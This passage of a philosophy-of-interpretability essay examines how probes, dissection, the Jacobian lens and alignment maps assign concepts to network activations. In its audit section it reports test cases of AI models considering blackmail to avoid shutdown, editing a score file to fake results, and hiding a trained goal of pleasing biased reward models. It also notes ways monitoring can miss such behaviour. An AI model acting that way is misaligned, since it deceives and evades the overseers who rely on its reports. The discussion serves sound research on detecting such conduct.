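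Realists won't accept this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are, among other things, "ontic". Philosophers usually call an explanation ontic if it cites what is in the system, whether or not that is convenient for us. A realist could say that the two-unit network contains h1 and h2 as separate parts, so B describes what is there and A is a redescription.

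A defender of the language-relative account can agree that the units exist, but the difference between their activations also exists and affects the output. To exclude that difference, the realist has to add a principle, such as "only single units count", which is a restriction on readout maps. The realist will say that the principle is true rather than merely chosen. The two sides then make the same predictions about this network, but they may still differ in their predictions about networks in general if one restriction is a better guide than another.

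*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a middle position on language in minds and networks. It argues that a linguistic theory can describe a real pattern even if no hard-coded circuit corresponds to it, and it expresses doubt that interpretability will clearly show which algorithms are "the real ones".

The choice of framework also affects what counts as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that implements the circuit for comparing pairs, except that one mismatched pair puts it into the state it normally enters for a match. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented that pair, but a more complicated circuit that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, and under that circuit the network made no mistake. As with the horse in fog, the state could represent either "match" or "match, or this one odd pair".

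Geiger and colleagues accept that calling it a mistake seems to require giving priority to the simpler but less accurate circuit. They suggest that this priority may be justified because the simpler circuit is more useful for prediction, or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. In the language-relative account, this means that a structure can misrepresent something on the inputs the framework covers only if the pass mark is below 100%. If every case has to match, a single error shows that the structure didn't represent the concept.

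### Do the network's later layers choose for us?

One objection is that researchers don't need to choose a reader, because the network already contains one. Whatever the hidden layer represents, it represents to the layers after it. Baker and colleagues' distinction between hypothetical and actual downstream systems strengthens this objection, since a researcher's list of permitted maps looks like a list of hypothetical readers.

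In the two-unit network, the output unit reads the hidden layer and computes only h1 − 2h2. If we permit only that readout, the hidden layer represents XOR but not OR, AND or the count. If we instead permit any readout that a unit of this kind could compute with different weights, the hidden layer represents all four. We can't choose between these two rules just from the fact that the output unit exists.

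In larger networks, we also have to decide how much of the network counts as the reader. Counting only a single unit in the next layer suggests permitting only linear maps, while counting all the remaining layers suggests permitting much more complicated ones.

The objection is still partly right. A map that no later layer could approximate is a poor choice for explaining why a network behaves as it does, and this rules out many frameworks. But if we want to build a lie detector, the detector does the reading, so the network's later layers needn't be able to do what it does.

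### Is the choice of maps a discovery?

Quine's followers will say that choosing a class of maps is like choosing a theory, and that evidence bears on both. Work on networks supports them. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to compare pairs of objects. Researchers couldn't find the comparison algorithm in sets of single units, but they found it once they allowed rotations of the activation space. Huang and colleagues found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task. For a task that checks whether a price lies between two numbers, a new version might give the price in Turkish lira. If a class of maps keeps producing correct predictions about new cases, we seem to have learned something about networks from it.

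The Othello experiments are another example. Li and colleagues changed the permitted maps, whereas Nanda and colleagues changed the vocabulary. Each team's answer was correct within its framework, but the editing experiments favoured Nanda and colleagues' choice, so it would be odd to call that choice merely a decision about how to talk.

It seems best to concede most of this objection. The language-relative account only requires researchers to state their framework before they run the test. If the test fails, they can say whether they are withdrawing the claim or changing the framework, and others can judge whether the change was reasonable. Evidence can guide the change, as it did for Othello, but it supports a statement tied to a purpose, such as "linear maps predict this model's behaviour on new inputs well". For another purpose, such as compressing the model's activations, a different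 class of maps might do better.

### When every answer is yes

If the permitted maps are too powerful, the test becomes worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, distinguish three hypotheses about how networks encode information: in single neurons, in linear subspaces, or in subspaces of any shape. Each suggests a class of maps. They prove that with the third class, and under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm. (One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. The two-unit network breaks it, which is why x1 remains unreadable there.)

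*deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* raises a similar worry about its own definition. If the mathematics let us divide a network into an ontology and a reasoner at any layer, the division might not be useful.

A Carnapian can say that this counts against one framework, not against frameworks in general. A medical test that is positive for everyone is useless, but it doesn't show that other medical tests are useless. Geiger and colleagues respond similarly. They accept that even a bizarre translation gives us, in principle, perfect control over the network for every "what if" question the algorithm covers. So they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want to know how a system will behave on new inputs or after more training, and a translation foreign to the way the system works is unlikely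 to help.

This reply doesn't say how powerful the maps should be. Sutter and colleagues think that once we give up the restriction to linear maps, we have "no principled way" to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The language-relative account doesn't provide one either. Its proponents can recommend precautions, such as fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others, or running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search also succeeds on the untrained copy, we can't infer anything from the result about what the network learned. Geiger and colleagues mention two more ambitious solutions. One is to permit only maps that are "natural" in some deep sense, and the other is to take content from an independent theory like those of the fourth view. Either would give a firmer answer but make the account less language-relative.

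### Two auditors who are both right

The most practical worry concerns safety audits. Suppose two auditors examine the same model with the same probe. The first tests the probe on conversations where following instructions means telling the truth, and reports that the model represents falsehood along the probe's direction. The second adds conversations where someone has told the model to answer falsely, finds that the probe ranks replies by obedience, and reports that the direction doesn't represent falsehood. If representation is relative to a framework, both reports may be correct. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release may then find neither report useful.

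The auditors disagree less than they seem to. Each can accept the other's scores, and the first could have predicted the second's result by running the probe on the extra conversations. If they predicted different scores for the same probe on the same conversations, at least one would be wrong, whichever framework they chose.

The regulator can also ask a more specific question, such as whether the probe will catch the model when a customer's instructions lead it to deceive someone else. That question determines which inputs matter, and the first auditor's set leaves them out. The first auditor's report may be true, but it is the wrong one to rely on for this decision.

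A developer could still run the tests first and then pick a framework in which the model passes. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should choose the inputs and the pass mark in advance. A developer who says only that a model "does not represent deception" relies on the same choices without stating them, so asking for the framework at least gives the regulator something to check.

The auditors may set different pass marks because one wants to miss as few lies as possible and the other wants to avoid false accusations. More facts about the network may show which errors each pass mark would lead to, but they won't settle which errors the auditors should accept.

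## Methods that find concepts from a given vocabulary

With many interpretability methods, researchers list named concepts before they examine the network, then match parts of the network to them. These methods can't find a concept that isn't on the list, even if the network relies on it heavily. Auditors who agree on the inputs and the pass mark can therefore still get different results if their lists differ.

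### Matching neurons to labels

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced for image networks in 2017, starts with pictures in which every region has a label, such as "airplane" or "sky". For each neuron, it marks the places where the neuron is most active and compares them with the places that carry each label. If A is the first set of places and L the second, their overlap is

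overlap(A, L) = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L|,

the number of places in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The neuron gets the label with the highest overlap. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of a network that had learned to classify scenes such as hangars and airfields. Bau and colleagues concluded that it had also learned the concept "airplane", which wasn't one of its classes.

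We can calculate the overlap for h1 in the two-unit network by treating the four inputs as the places. We count h1 as active when it is above ½, which happens for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose our only labels are "x1 is 1" and "x2 is 1". The first applies only to (1, 0) and (1, 1), two of the three inputs that activate h1, so its overlap with h1 is 2/3. The second label's overlap is also 2/3. If we add the label OR, its overlap is 3/3 = 1, because it applies to exactly the three inputs that activate h1.

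| Labels available | Best label if h1 counts as active above ½ | Best label if h1 counts as active above 1½ |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | Tie between x1 and x2 (2/3) | Tie between x1 and x2 (1/2) |
| x1, x2, OR | OR (1) | Tie between x1 and x2 (1/2) |
| x1, x2, OR, AND | OR (1) | AND (1) |

With the longest list, h1 gets a perfect score as either OR or AND, depending on the threshold. But h1 is the number of ones, which has three possible values, so no yes-or-no label can describe it.

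Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the vocabulary by searching for combinations of labels built with AND, OR and NOT. Given only the labels x1 and x2, this search would find "x1 OR x2" for h1, with a score of 1. But formulas built from x1 and x2 can pick out *any* set of the four inputs, so one of them would fit h1 perfectly whichever inputs activated it. A high score is therefore less informative when the search allows longer formulas.

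Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, let researchers define a concept with examples. To test for stripes, a researcher trains a linear probe to tell striped pictures from random ones. The probe's direction is the vector for "stripes". The researcher then checks how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra".

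This frees researchers from a fixed list of labels, but they still have to think of the concept first. Räz compares the problem with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. If we pick the best explanation from a limited set, we can't be sure it is true, because the true one may not be in the set. Letting people inspect the pictures themselves doesn't fully solve this. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane, and, as in Quine's rabbit example, both descriptions fit the same region of the picture.

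### Adding rules between the labels

Some methods replace the list of labels with a formal ontology, which also specifies how the concepts are related, for example that every dog is an animal. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) trains small "mapping networks" to predict from a larger network's activations which of the ontology's concepts apply. Suppose the larger network classifies pictures of trains, and the ontology includes the rule that a train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. If the mapping networks detect both cars, a reasoning program can derive "war train" and cite the two cars to justify the larger network's answer.

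The derivation is valid, but its rule comes from the ontology. The mapping networks are also only probes, so the larger network might still have recognised the train by its colour.

Concept Induction uses a much bigger ontology, with about two million classes from Wikipedia's concept hierarchy. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*. For each neuron, a program searches for a class that covers the pictures that strongly activate the neuron and excludes those that don't. With so many classes, the right concept is less likely to be missing, but a wrong one is more likely to fit by chance. The researchers therefore collect new pictures that match the proposed label and check whether these also activate the neuron.

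### The Jacobian lens

The tokens a language model can output are a ready-made vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) uses them to read the intermediate layers of Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which tokens an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

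At each position t in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. Call this list h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ. After the final layer, a fixed matrix W_U turns the list into a score for each token. If we change h_ℓ,t slightly, the final lists at position t and at later positions change as well. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that says how much each number in a final list changes for a small change in each number of h_ℓ,t. The lens uses an average of these tables,

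J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where E is the average over positions t, over positions t′ at or after t, and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text. To read a state h, we compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then look at the top-ranked tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space, so every token in the vocabulary gets exactly one direction per layer.

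The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly to the intermediate state. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier layers. Another method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that predicts the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the answer rather than the intermediate steps they were looking for.

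The two-unit network has a single output, y = h1 − 2h2. The derivative of y with respect to the hidden layer is (1, −2) for every input, so the lens would find one direction, the one that reads XOR. Suppose we attach a second output that computes OR as h1 − h2. The lens would then find (1, −1) as well, although the hidden layer hasn't changed. Network dissection also produces more findings when it is given more labels.

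The averaging can also hide effects that depend on context. Raising the input x1 from 0 to 1 raises the network's output by 1 if x2 is 0, and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. The average effect is zero, even though x1 matters in both cases. A concept that pushes the output in opposite directions in different contexts could therefore be hard to find with an averaged lens.

### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activation space has dimensions, so combinations of token directions may be able to produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues define a narrower set, the J-space, as the states that can be built by adding at most k token directions with nonnegative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less. Beyond about 25 directions, adding another typically improved the match to the model's actual state no more than a random direction would. They call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary"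 and vary it between experiments.

The J-space part of a state is the point in this set nearest to that state. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Its contents were mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switched to the next word of the output. Gurnee and colleagues compare the layers in between with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain.

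### Swapping and removing words

The main tests are interventions. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at intermediate layers. The experimenters then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state. If v_s and v_t are the two directions and V is the matrix with these as its columns, the new state is

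h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V†h,

where c lists the two amounts, V† is the pseudoinverse that extracts them, and σ swaps them. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. After the swap, the model answered 6.

On 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "ant" direction might already contain a bit of "6", so the experimenters also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

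These swaps don't show that the token directions are special, since other directions for the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations and subtracting a baseline. They split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| What they swapped | Model names the new item when asked what it is thinking of | Model's answer to a two-step question changes as expected |
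|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the first column, success means that the new item reached the model's top five choices. The remainder contained about 93% of the variance in the first experiment and at least 85% in the second, yet it had much less effect than the small part. When the experimenters also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder's success rate on the two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%. This is the best evidence that the lens picks out something that functions differently in the network, because the method did not require the small part to have most of the effect.

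Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, language and continent together, as expected if one direction serves many purposes. But of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its own directions for them don't match the ones the lens assigns to the words.

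The experimenters also removed the J-space's contents by deleting the ten most active token directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Under the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment and grammar barely changed. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

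The model can use some information without it entering the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 wrapped text at a fixed width, the lens showed no number tokens, although the earlier study of line breaks found that the model has to track the line's length. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. On the second view, the model represents the count in both tasks because it uses the count in both. The lens alone would reveal the count only when a question called for it.

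### What the lens found in safety audits

Anthropic also tried the lens on tests for bad behaviour. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the experimenters deleted the directions for about 27 tokens connected with tests and pretence, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

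In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. Other researchers had trained a model to please biased reward models and to hide this aim. In that model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens did not find them in the model that had it.

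Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the lens "reveals [the model's] intentions" in the score-file case. This goes further than the evidence, because "manipulation" could be the model's plan, its judgement of what it is doing, or a description of the kind of text it is writing. The token "fake" could mean even more things. The research paper interprets it as suspicion of a test in the blackmail case, as recognition of forged search results in another, and as a sign of the model's own dishonesty in a third. These interpretations are plausible, but they come from the surrounding text, not the lens. The underlying problem, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the lens gives a "bag" of concepts without showing how they fit together. Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" raises the same problem.

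They also don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough for safety. A well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as line wrapping does, and a plan might involve a concept that has no token.

### The model's categories or its tokens?

In one of the commentaries Anthropic invited for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish the J-space from a "W-space", the representations that serve as the model's workspace, if it has one. The W-space might have a single representation for dogs, where the vocabulary has "Dog", "DOG", " dog" and "chien". It might have one for sheepdogs, which may have no token of their own, and separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that something happens to. The vocabulary also contains many meaningless fragments of punctuation.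 On this hypothesis, the experiments worked because part of the J-space approximates part of the W-space.

They also question one of the structural findings. Later parts of the network amplify token directions more strongly than other directions, by a factor of roughly ten at the peak, and Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-space broadcasts its contents. But the lens selects directions by their effect on later output, so we should expect it to find influential ones, even if they have little else in common.

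One result from Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the token directions only approximate the true workspace directions. When they ran the amplification test on entries from a sparse autoencoder, the entries most closely aligned with the J-space were amplified even more than the token directions in the early workspace layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these entries may be closer to the true directions, because an entry doesn't have to match a single token.

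The clearest sign that the vocabulary matters comes from Neel Nanda, who tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, which can be whole phrases. He and two student researchers found that four of these tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", appeared in the lens's output after ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or verse. They were much less prominent when the text made the genre clear. Steering the model away from these tokens made it miss puns and rhymes more often. For instance, when told that a boiled egg every morning is "hard to beat", the steered model explained the health benefits of eggs.

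Nanda suspects that English models have similar representations that the lens can't show, because no single English token means "what does this sentence mean". If he is right, the lens could show a process in one model and miss the same process in another. The finding is preliminary. The steering test used only two hand-picked prompts for each kind of wordplay, deleting the tokens instead of steering against them had little effect, and steering can damage a model.

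Nanda got mixed results when he tried to repeat the main findings. The multilingual tests worked, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. For two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, so those results don't show that Qwen used the intermediate step. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, though Nanda says his own errors or the weaker model could explain this. He is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and thinks the lens gives useful but noisy access to it.

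So the lens seems to find whichever of the model's categories happen to lie close to a token. Tokens are a better vocabulary than an arbitrary list of labels, since the model learned to use them during training. But developers fix the list of tokens before training, largely by how often strings of characters occur in text, which is a poor guide to the concepts a model will need. In the language-relative account's terms, the tokens are the vocabulary, J_ℓ supplies the readout map, and the swaps are the test. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the vocabulary to multi-token words and phrases, though they think these methods can be improved.

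### Concepts without words

A longer list of phrases won't help if nobody has a phrase for the concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻, and looked for a direction v with few nonzero entries such that

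v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. The direction then stands for something that distinguishes the better plan, whether or not chess players have a name for it.

Most directions found this way would be useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another version of the network on positions that exemplified it, then checking whether that network chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. They tested whether the concept was new by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's games could account for the direction better than activations from human games could.

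They then gave puzzles based on the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning the concepts rather than from practice with that sort of puzzle. The experiment is a rare attempt to teach people a network's concepts through examples, without naming or defining them.

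Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that our existing vocabulary doesn't cover. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they add a new token to a language model and train only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training examples show how the model should respond when the new word appears in a request. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. These results show that the technique works, but English can already describe length and variety, so they don't show that it can capture a concept people lack.

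A follow-up with Oyvind Tafjord, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), also asks the model what the new word means. After learning a word for incorrect answers, a model described it as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions passed this test even though they contained ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept, so they would mislead a person reading them.

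### Describing activations in sentences

Other methods avoid a fixed list by producing free text. In principle, this lets them express relations between concepts that single tokens can't, such as "the user is probably testing me" where the lens shows "test" and "user". Gurnee and colleagues mention three versions. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and have the model describe it, or train a model to answer questions about activations. They can also train a natural-language autoencoder to turn the activation into text and then rebuild the activation from that text alone. These methods take much more computation than the lens and may produce confabulations, which are descriptions with no basis in the activation.

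A fluent description of a neuron is easy to believe even when it is wrong, so researchers need to test it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) tested whether descriptions could predict activations. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested such descriptions more strictly and found that even the highest-confidence ones had high error rates. Intervening on the neurons also gave little or no evidence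 that they played the causal role described.

An autoencoder has a built-in check, since leaving important information out of the text should make the activation harder to rebuild. But accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that the text is true. If one program labels the three states of the two-unit network's hidden layer "zebra", "teapot" and "Tuesday", and another learns to turn each word back into its state, the rebuilding will be perfect even though the words don't describe the states. Training a language model to write the descriptions makes such a code less likely, because the model starts out using words in their ordinary senses, but further training could still change how it uses them.

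A model that answers questions about another model's activations has a problem similar to that of a powerful probe. If the activation contains "France", the answering model can supply "Paris" from its own knowledge, whether or not the original model represented Paris. Researchers could test a description by changing the activation and checking whether the description changes to match, or by using the description to predict what the original model will do next.

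Methods can also be checked against each other. Gurnee and colleagues measured awareness of being tested with both the lens and natural-language autoencoders, and the results tended to agree. Nanda sees this as some support for each method, but notes that both rely on how the model represents words, so they could share errors. The team also gave the tools to an automated auditor. By Nanda's reading, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural-language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at explaining reward hacking and unexpected switches of language. He isn't sure the answers used for scoring were right, because he doesn't fully trust the natural-language autoencoders behind them. Models with deliberately planted goals, such as scoring well with biased reward models, provide more reliable answers to score against. But Nanda suspects that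 planting a goal may also make the model represent it all the time, which would make it easier to find than a goal the model acquired on its own.

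## Does one description of a network beat the others?

When two good methods describe the same network differently, a realist expects every description but one to fail on some new input or intervention as the tests get harder. Trivial differences, such as the order in which the units are listed, don't count. A realist also expects separately trained networks to tend to develop the same units, because on this view the units come from the task or the world, not the researcher. A relativist expects several descriptions to pass every test that doesn't favour one of them from the start, and expects the most useful one to depend on the purpose.

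Both predictions are hard to refute, because the realist can always say that nobody has run the decisive test yet, and the relativist can agree that most descriptions of a network are bad. But different descriptions that still do equally well under demanding tests are evidence for the relativist, and networks that independently develop the same structure are evidence for the realist.

### How a map can fit any algorithm

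The relativist can start with the theorem of Sutter and colleagues that, under five assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm.

| Assumption | Reason to accept it |
|---|---|
| We could list all possible inputs, one after another | True of texts and of digital images |
| Different inputs put every layer in different states | Almost certain for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are still random |
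| From every layer, some state leads to each possible output | Language models seem able to produce all of their tokens in practice |
| The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, with a unit to spare in each layer | Modern networks are much bigger than the algorithms people propose |
| The network solves the task, as the algorithm does | Researchers rarely analyse a network that fails at its task |

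The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The first two assumptions guarantee that we can list the states that ordinary runs produce in a layer, and that each state comes from only one input. There are more real numbers than places on any list, so the map can give each state its own code number and write that number into every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so we can read a variable of the algorithm from its coordinate by looking up the input and computing the variable's value.

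Interventions are harder because a swap replaces one coordinate with its value from another run, leaving a mixture of coordinates from different inputs. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so we can choose which network state the map assigns to it. We work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and pick an unused state from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that there are enough such states for each mixture to have its own. The network's output then matches the algorithm's after every swap.

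We can do this by hand for a slightly larger version of the two-unit network. The original doesn't satisfy the second assumption, so we add a third hidden unit, h3 = x1, with an output weight of 0. One possible algorithm copies x1 into a variable V and outputs V XOR x2. The network doesn't work this way, since its output depends only on the sum of the inputs, not on h3.

We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and give their hidden states the codes (1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 4). The first coordinate stands for V. If we swap V from the input (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0), we get the code (1, 3, 3). The algorithm then has V = 0 and x2 = 0, so it outputs 0. We therefore declare that (1, 3, 3) stands for the hidden state (4, 2, 0), from which the network outputs 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. After we do the same for the other 11 mixtures, using a new hidden state each time, the network's output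 matches the algorithm's in all 16 swaps.

No linear map could achieve this. If a linear map doesn't change the output when V keeps its value, it must change the output by the same amount whenever V goes from 0 to 1. But the algorithm requires that switch in V to raise the output when x2 is 0 and lower it when x2 is 1.

We had to run the algorithm ourselves to decide where the map should send each mixture, so the algorithm's computation is built into the map. The perfect score is therefore no evidence of how the network computes XOR.

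### What happened when researchers trained such maps

Sutter and colleagues trained maps on actual networks, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They used a reversible neural network as the flexible map. In one task, indirect object identification, the network must complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the answer.

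The trained maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. They also reached 100% in untrained models that are too small to learn the task. On hierarchical equality, which involves comparing two pairs of objects, the most flexible maps scored over 80% on a small network with random weights. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results go further than the theorem.

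One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step, fitted poorly with every kind of map, staying at about 50%. The team suspects that its flexible map wasn't powerful enough, since the layer does seem to contain the information.

As the network trained, less powerful maps began to score well. The largest language model, with 410 million parameters, started to get the names right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

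That last result seems to favor realism, because it suggests that training put something into the network that a simple map can find. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

The flexible maps also had low accuracy on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in their training sentences. A map that captured the model's way of tracking word order should have worked on new names.

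"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" describes the resulting choice. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss anything the network encodes in another form, but if they allow every map, they will find every algorithm in every network. The paper recommends deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding.

### Putnam's argument about rocks and automata

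Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked the idea that a physical system carries out a computation whenever we can map its states onto the computation's states. Putnam argued that on this view every physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules.

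Suppose a rock warms in the sun and passes through the states r1, r2, r3 and r4. We want it to implement an automaton that goes through A, B, A, B. We define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4". Every time the automaton changes from A to B, so does the rock.

The usual reply is that an implementation must also match what the automaton would have done in other circumstances. The automaton's rules determine what it would have done if it had started in B, but the rock's temperature on one sunny morning doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. David Chalmers described computations whose states have several components, and also required the physical system to have corresponding parts that affect each other in the same pattern. According to Geiger and colleagues, philosophers have presumed that such stricter causal and counterfactual conditions would avoid the triviality arguments.

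The theorem casts doubt on that. In our example, V has a coordinate of its own, and the network gives the right answer to "what if V had been 0?" for every input. So the map meets the conditions that the rock fails, at least for values that V takes on some input, which are the values researchers normally test. In both cases, somebody made up the map after looking at the answers. Putnam's critics didn't need to restrict the map because they had other ways to exclude the rock, but interpretability researchers do have to restrict it.

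### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps aren't safe. It is a follow-up to the earlier paper, and all four researchers from that paper worked on it.

Suppose one direction in a layer separates masculine subjects from feminine ones, and an unrelated direction makes a plural verb more likely. A linear map can combine the two so that swapping "man" for "woman" reads the gender from the first direction but moves the state along the second. The model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", as though feminine subjects took plural verbs, although English has no such rule. The paper calls a spurious finding like this a parasite feature. It proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has both directions and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first. A similar proof with stricter conditions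 covers rotations.

The team produced this false rule in a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a map only a little more flexible than a rotation. Nobody would have believed that rule, but their second case is more worrying because the variable was plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark included the hypothesis that language models do the same. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry in it. With the slightly more flexible map, the team found a supposed carry, and swapping it changed the tens digit as expected.

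The team then deleted the two dimensions the map had used. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. So the model can add almost as well without those dimensions, although the paper acknowledges that other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. The same "carry" could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying a one never does.

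The paper also suggests how to recognise a parasite. The researchers moved the model's state around the plane the map had picked out and recorded the model's output at each point. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular sentences already lay in the region where the model prefers singular verbs, and plural sentences lay in the plural region. For both parasites, the inputs differed along a direction at right angles to the one along which the output changed.

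This helps the realist more than it hurts. A high score on swaps isn't enough, even with simple maps, but the carry failed a test that it hadn't been built to pass. A relativist can add the same test to the framework, but then it is hard to deny that the new framework better shows how the model adds.

### Twelve descriptions of two units

Descriptions can tie even without exotic maps or parasites. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network under interventions, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that even a perfect match shows where each variable is only if we also require every variable to have its own separate block of the network.

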